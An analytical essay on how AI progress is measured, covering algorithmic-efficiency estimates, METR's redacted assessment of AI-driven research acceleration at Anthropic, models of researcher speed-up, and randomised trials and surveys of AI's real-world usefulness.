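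The slope is an even larger source of uncertainty than the compute figures.

| Model family used to estimate the slope | Slope $k$ | Yearly efficiency gain, from the most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly efficiency gain, from the models with the best methods (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

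A low slope means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Effective compute grew about 16-fold a year with the Llama 2 slope and nearly 100-fold with the Llama 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for the gain from better methods among the most capable models is therefore 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold a year. The last column tracks the models with the highest $b_m$ at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and gives a central estimate of about 9-fold a year.

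The equation also assumes that $k$ is the same for small and large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of how this could fail. A new design might save about 10% of the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but 75% in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The size of the improvement would then depend on the size of the run, so a single yearly rate couldn't describe it.

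The other commonly quoted rate is about 3-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) traces it to a 2024 study by Ho and others, which measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same rate to project a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026, which is three years of compounding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, also from a 2024 study. At 6-fold a year, the gain over the same three years would be 216-fold. The 2026 report also puts growth in training compute at about 5-fold a year.

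Part of the difference between 3 and 6 could come from what the studies measured. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On Anthropic's internal capability index, they scored 130, 133 and 140. A study of text prediction would therefore find hardly any of the progress that a study of capabilities would find across these models. The 2024 study also stopped before reasoning models arrived. But since the newer estimate's range runs from 1 to 50, the two estimates don't conflict, and they can't show that methods began improving faster.

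Some estimates lie well outside 3 to 6:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that core learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. This leaves out the original benefit of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and improvements that let models handle longer texts.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A 60-fold gain would exceed the 26-fold growth in effective compute implied by Ho and colleagues' average slope, so training compute would have had to shrink. The figure therefore needs a much lower slope or a different definition of efficiency.

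Assuming a 6-fold rather than a 3-fold yearly gain from better methods has a large effect on forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better methods to get about 11-fold, which it rounds down to 10. With a 6-fold gain from methods, the product would be 22.5-fold. After five years, the two unrounded forecasts would differ by a factor of 32.

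### What outsiders can observe

Chip shipments, the land and power that data centres use, and published prices all provide evidence about the industry that doesn't depend on companies disclosing their training runs. But none of them isolates the compute that went into a particular model.

Chip shipments show how much computing power is becoming available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s because the newer chips are also faster, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, that quarter's shipments could do $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, enough for 54 training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP each. Even a perfect count of chips would therefore set only a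 very loose upper limit on the size of any one run.

Most chips may not go to the companies with the best models, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Leading companies can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share, but only until they have most of it.

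Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the record followed the seven-month trend throughout, Horinger had about as much capacity as the record holder did 27 months earlier.

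The comparison covers one site in each country and leaves out all the others, including any that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it doesn't show that Chinese AI is 27 months behind. Capacity also doesn't show what a site is used for, because the same chips can be used to train a new model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions.

Falling prices are evidence of greater efficiency, though mainly in running models. *From AGI to ASI* cites studies that found the cost of running models falling at rates similar to those estimated for training efficiency, though the studies cover less than a decade.

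A price also covers both computation and the company's profit margin, so it can fall because chips get cheaper or competition increases. If better methods, cheaper chips and thinner margins each halved the price of an answer, the price would fall eightfold even though methods had improved only twofold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the gain in the efficiency of running models to distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of ever-better large ones. The small model is cheap to run, but its price per question needn't reflect what the large model cost to train. Prices can therefore fall a lot even if training methods improve much less.

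Spending figures have similar limits. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost less than 2% of that quarter's total. The total doesn't show how Anthropic divided the money among training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements against its internal data.

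## What an outside team could learn inside a company

In 2026, METR saw many of the internal figures at Anthropic that outsiders usually have to guess. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team with the combined hours of two or three full-time employees investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's work on better AI. METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

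METR's team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It therefore analysed Anthropic's test results without repeating the tests, so any mistake in how Anthropic ran them would carry over into METR's estimates.

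METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR took no payment but used free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

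### The speed-up and its ranges

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers models the company never released. METR dated the unreleased models by the day most employees could use them, then compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Speed-up over the earlier pace | What the figure covers |
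|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Errors in each model's score, for one choice of models and one method |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Central estimates under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The estimate with models from all developers included |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | The judgement of most of the team, from all the evidence it saw |

The interval around the estimated speed-up of 1.9 extends further above it than below, as often happens with a ratio of two uncertain rates. On METR's chart, scores since October 2025 rise by about 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. If the earlier rate were 12, the speed-up would be 2.4, and if it were 18, the speed-up would be 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slower, earlier period. METR notes that its estimate could be too high if progress at Anthropic was unusually slow before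 late 2025.

More precise scores would not narrow the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that the range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Such a change stretches some parts of the capability scale relative to others, which can create or hide an acceleration, as with the ECI. METR attached no probability to the range. Each end is also a central estimate with its own error, so the uncertainty extends beyond both.

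METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison is misleading and 1.4 is too low. It isn't possible to tell from the public figures which is right.

The judgement of "about 2" applies only to well-specified tasks. It draws on evidence beyond the benchmarks, and the team was not unanimous. METR didn't say how likely the pace was to fall between 1.3 and 3, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels those figures "CI", as though they were a calculated confidence interval. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified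 tasks and summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress never sped up, and that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump, perhaps because it was a bigger model, with the same slope before and after it. A jump and a steeper slope can look identical for a while. At the old pace of 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 14 points would produce the same 29-point gain in twelve months as a nearly doubled pace. A year later, the two forecasts would be 14 points apart, about a year's progress at the old pace.

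Mowshowitz accepts that this reading is consistent with the public data but argues that it is inconsistent with the unreleased models' scores, which keep rising faster than the old trend. Adding those scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

The unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in slope, but not a jump combined with a smaller change. In a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times with a ten-week delay before the slope changed. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would. dprkay guesses that the pace is now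 double the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026.

### How much of it is due to AI

A faster trend doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which removes one obvious explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

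If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. If AI's share were 60%, that figure would be 1.6. Uncertainty about the overall pace matters more. With AI's share held at 80%, the figure would be 1.24 if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.6 if it were 3 times as fast.

The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. But by dprkay's count, two of the eleven quoted researchers mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

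*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend showed no such change then, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and ordinary ECI scores are enough to show it. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because agents were too weak at the time.

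This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026, but METR's reasons for that view are mostly redacted. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising as its models improve, that would favour AI assistance as the cause, but a steady pace would fit either explanation.

### What redaction does to a reader

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. A table in the assessment describes what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

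Redaction makes some conclusions harder to check than others. Outside readers can test the AECI trend to some extent, as dprkay did, because METR published a chart of the scores, but they can't test the 80% figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims for forecasters, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

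Without the data, readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. The team had relevant expertise and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which are both reasons to take its judgement seriously. But METR described its access as unprecedented, so there are few similar judgements to show how often they turn out right. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

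Readers can't safely guess whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the case for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up, which suggests that its most effective methods are among the redactions. The full evidence for acceleration might therefore be stronger than the public evidence. But Anthropic also redacted the non-AI explanation that one of its researchers preferred, so some of the missing evidence probably weakens the case that AI is responsible.

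Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. But it would let other analysts try those interpretations and see whether they also arrive at 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Speeding up other labs would be a real drawback of publishing, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but the redactions leave the public with less evidence on whether it is.

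### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about the same question in its August risk report, and had access to a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

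The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it should have said how close that estimate, 1.97, was to the threshold of 2. That gap is meaningless given the errors in any measurement of this kind, yet a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic did express less confidence in its assessment in the public report, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Readers could learn from this that the estimate was uncertain, but not what it was.

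The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the same factor. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

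METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up wouldn't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold even if it were exact, because METR compared against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that fastest pace was 18 points a year, rather than the average of 15, a rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only 1.6.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

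Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from several assumptions that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, so she reasoned from the published conclusions.

She starts by assuming that AI caused roughly the whole doubling. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let $r$ be the overall speed-up and $s$ the share of earlier growth, on a logarithmic scale, that came from methods. The growth in methods must then speed up by

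$$1 + \frac{r-1}{s}$$

If methods supplied half of earlier growth, doubling total growth through methods alone would require them to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are a 6-fold yearly gain from methods and about 4.5-fold from training compute. On those estimates, methods supplied 54% of growth and would have to improve 2.8 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

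Next, she assumes that finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and that the two matter equally. In a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas, the pace of discovery is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

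Her last assumption is that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so the labour that doubled the pace in late 2025 would no longer be enough a year later. She adjusts the answer to about 10 and says that a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

The tenfold figure refers to speed, not to the number of staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold speed-up as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee work four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would usually achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

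The table shows how the answer changes. Its figures use the 54% share for methods and leave out the last adjustment. The exponent is the power to which the model raises labour, and equal importance gives 0.5.

| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Overall pace 2, exponent 0.5 | 8.1 |
| AI caused only 80% of the doubling | 6.1 |
| Overall pace 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Overall pace 3 | 22 |
| Exponent 0.55 | 6.7 |
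| Exponent 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Exponent 0.3 | 32 |

Squaring increases the result far more than any other step. It turns 2.8 into 8.1 and magnifies any error in the measured pace. It also has little direct evidence behind it, since Cotra chose to treat labour and experiments as equally important as a simple starting point. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped her with the modelling, has suggested an exponent of about 0.55, which changes the answer only modestly. But if experiments are much more important than labour, the required speed-up quickly becomes implausibly large, and a reader would have more reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

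Cotra notes that her answer is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is weak support because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

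Kwa (2026), giving his own opinion and not METR's, estimated a much lower number, about 2.5. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding, the same kind of model gives a speed-up of $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, which he lowered because some of the extra code was less valuable. Running Cotra's first two steps backwards from 2.5 gives an overall pace of only 1.3 times the old one. Kwa's figure doesn't refute Cotra's, because it is a few months older and counts only help with coding, but the gap between 2.5 and 10 shows that the public evidence does little to constrain the answer.

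Even if Cotra is right about labour, research may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of experimental compute stops extra labour from helping at all, but he thinks such a shortage could become a constraint later. He adds that readers who doubt AI's role should conclude instead that the same research effort now produces more progress.

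### What companies could disclose

A company and an evaluator can agree on redaction rules before work starts, but a company's right to redact does not reliably predict how much readers will see. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Those reviewers had relied only on the internal risk report, whereas the November team saw far more but could publish much less of what it saw. Rules would help most if they named in advance the kinds of figures that a company may not remove. For example, a company could set a measure of training efficiency to 100 in October 2025 and publish only the changes, which would show whether progress sped up without revealing how.

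Descriptions of the missing evidence, like METR's table, let readers see which conclusions depend on it, but not what it implies. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. And a company can leave evidence out of a document from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no redactions that needed comment in Anthropic's February report, although the company's argument relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. A useful description would therefore cover all the non-public evidence behind a claim, not just the redacted passages.

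That staff survey also shows why summaries can't replace data. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one, a mistake that a reader with only the summary couldn't have found. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but it considered the evidence in the report inadequate.

If companies had to publish the same measures on fixed dates, they could not choose what to release after seeing the results. To check METR's main estimate, analysts would need the scores of unreleased models, the dates when staff began using them, and the growth of training compute and headcount. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private audits cannot yet replace public disclosure, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify and the field has no settled methods.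 There is no settled method for measuring research acceleration either, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of method.

Legal demands could obtain evidence that companies refuse to share. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike METR, Congress wouldn't need the company's goodwill to get access. But a subpoena would give the documents to legislators, who might not publish them, and it would cover only one company at one time. A law requiring regular disclosures from every leading developer would be more useful for measuring a trend.

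The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further in *Plan A*, its proposed agreement between the United States and China. The plan's central idea, described in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), is that everyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can, including training code and experimental results. This would almost completely remove the evidence problem, but it would give every developer the methods that Anthropic redacted, so the plan also includes joint regulation of what developers may build.

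## Slow evidence from real use

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps people is to randomly assign who may use it, then compare the results. These randomised trials need fewer assumptions than the calculations that put the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers anywhere from 2.5-fold to tenfold. Surveys and official statistics are weaker evidence about cause and effect, but they cover far more people. All three measure what happens when people use AI for actual work, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know. But most take months or years, and the models change in the meantime.

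### How far behind a study falls

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every $D$ months, a study whose data are $L$ months old describes models whose horizon is only a fraction of the current one:

$$\text{fraction} = 2^{-L/D}$$

The time horizon on METR's chart has doubled about every four months, Newsroom America reports. A study published nine months after its data were collected therefore describes models with about a fifth ($2^{-9/4}$) of the current horizon. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the fraction would be 41%. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would make the fraction 18%, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

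The calculation shows only how far the models have advanced. Usefulness may not grow in proportion to the horizon, so a model with a fifth of the horizon doesn't necessarily provide a fifth of the benefit.

The size of an effect, such as the minutes a tool saves, is specific to the models tested and goes out of date with them. Findings about people and procedures last longer. A better model doesn't make cells grow faster in a dish, and people who misjudge how long a task took will probably keep doing so. Knowledge of how a research method fails also stays useful.

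### Developers who thought they were faster

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from that period.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

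The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size was uncertain even for the models of early 2025. If the best models' horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown to about 23 times its length by December 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. The 19% estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is stronger evidence, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they overestimated AI's help by 22 percentage points.

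METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

If the returning developers' result is accurate, a task that took 119 minutes with early-2025 AI would take about 82 with the later tools, or 31% less. Over roughly the same period, the best measured time horizon grew about fivefold. METR doesn't take the developers' result at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

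A trial can miss most of a speed-up if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI shortens each by 10%. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they lack AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran an agent on one task while doing another also found it hard to report how long either task had taken.

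METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer and calls the new data a sign of "material acceleration". That conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on interviews, because both intervals include zero. A large time saving can also overstate the gain in value. For example, the developer with the 20-hour task might never have thought it worth doing by hand.

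Some posts presented the update's 18% as a proven productivity gain, which *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. VibecodedThis wrongly wrote in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that the follow-up never happened.

METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but the trial would no longer sample their normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also stop them from withholding tasks, but random error would grow because METR would be comparing 57 developers instead of 800 tasks. This design would also give people who dislike working without AI even more reason to stay away. METR could also run shorter, more intensive trials and pay developers more.

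### Novices in a real laboratory

Volunteers without established habits are easier to keep in a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks between June and August 2025, they tried to teach themselves five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

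The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

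Partial progress is more informative when so few people finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence because they added it after the planned one. It still suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

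Tests on a computer gave a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4, which is the better comparison with the 1.4 from the laboratory. The gap is still wide, but the two experiments had different participants and tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of practical work.

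The trial was published six months after it ended. By December 2026 it was 16 months old, long enough for the time horizon to double four times, a 16-fold increase. Some of the obstacles participants faced may have shrunk since then. For example, models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer ones may do so less. Other obstacles were physical, and a better chatbot won't necessarily remove the need to practise. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because video shows how to handle equipment.

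Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. The METR developers overestimated a tool they were using, but in this study enthusiasm grew among people who weren't using the tool. Neither group's opinion could replace the measured result.

### Hours saved by self-report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, used a faster method: asking scientists about their own work. The study's survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

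In a 40-hour week, seven hours is a saving of about 17%. The developers in METR's study reported a saving of 20% when they had lost time, so a self-report of this size is compatible with no saving. The scientists may still be right, because they had newer models and different work, and nobody has measured how far their estimates are off. But they had to estimate how long the same week's work would have taken without AI, which the developers did badly.

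The survey is better evidence on questions that don't require scientists to imagine working without AI, such as whether they have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly half said they did, according to Gamble. This suggests that AI speeds up thinking and writing more than it speeds up experiments, and Hall (2026) reports the same contrast in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If experiments take 60% of a project, halving the time for everything else shortens the project by only 20%, and this kind of limit will remain even as estimates of hours saved change.

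Expectations are even further from being measurements. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). They had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, so the sample probably included few people who find AI useless.

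METR turned to self-reports after its second trial. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, METR published a survey in May 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. METR's first trial is the best reason to treat that range with caution. METR still thinks carefully chosen questions, combined with records of how people spend their time, could be useful.

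### One question about business use, worded two ways

Official statistics avoid relying on enthusiastic volunteers by sampling the whole economy. The best-known American series on AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and sends each group the questionnaire every 12 weeks, so it can publish new results every two weeks, faster than almost any trial.

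From September 2023, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from just under 4% to roughly 10% in autumn 2025. Late in 2025 the bureau changed the question to ask about AI in any business function, and the reported rate rose to roughly 17%.

Both answers can be correct. A builder who used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question, because the chatbot did no building work, and yes to the new one. But joining the two series would show an AI boom that came mostly from the change in wording. At its earlier pace, the reported rate doubled about every 17 months, so the new wording raised it about as much as 13 months of growth would have. The best way to connect two such series is to give each wording to a random half of the sample for a few rounds and measure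 the difference.

Neither version measures how much AI helps. A business that used a chatbot once in two weeks counts the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI. If businesses aren't weighted by size, a two-person bakery also counts the same as a national bank, so the share of workers who use AI can be very different from the share of businesses that do. The survey is good evidence of how widely AI is spreading among firms as long as its wording stays the same, but it can't show whether the models are improving.

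### Benchmarks against delegated work

AI companies can measure real use faster than anyone else because they hold the records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Google released internal data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

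Naam compared these figures with METR-style time horizons, which he derived from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also converted the score of the best model on 1 September, which gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The first pair of ratios, 33 and 41, is the fairer comparison because it matches the models on both sides.

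Naam's internal figure for OpenAI roughly matches what the published success rates imply. The values in the table come from fitting METR's usual curve to each month's two rates, placed at task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
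| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But the table weakens his claim that real capabilities are growing far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Growth is far slower at 80% success, but at 50% the same data imply a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's four. The 80% figures also lie far outside the two ranges used here. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and at 38% it would have been under 7. Better performance on long tasks shortens the horizon here because of the defect Barry found in METR's curve.

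METR's tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, while OpenAI's are whatever researchers chose to delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. If researchers split their requests evenly between those two jobs, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% with no change in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its trend.

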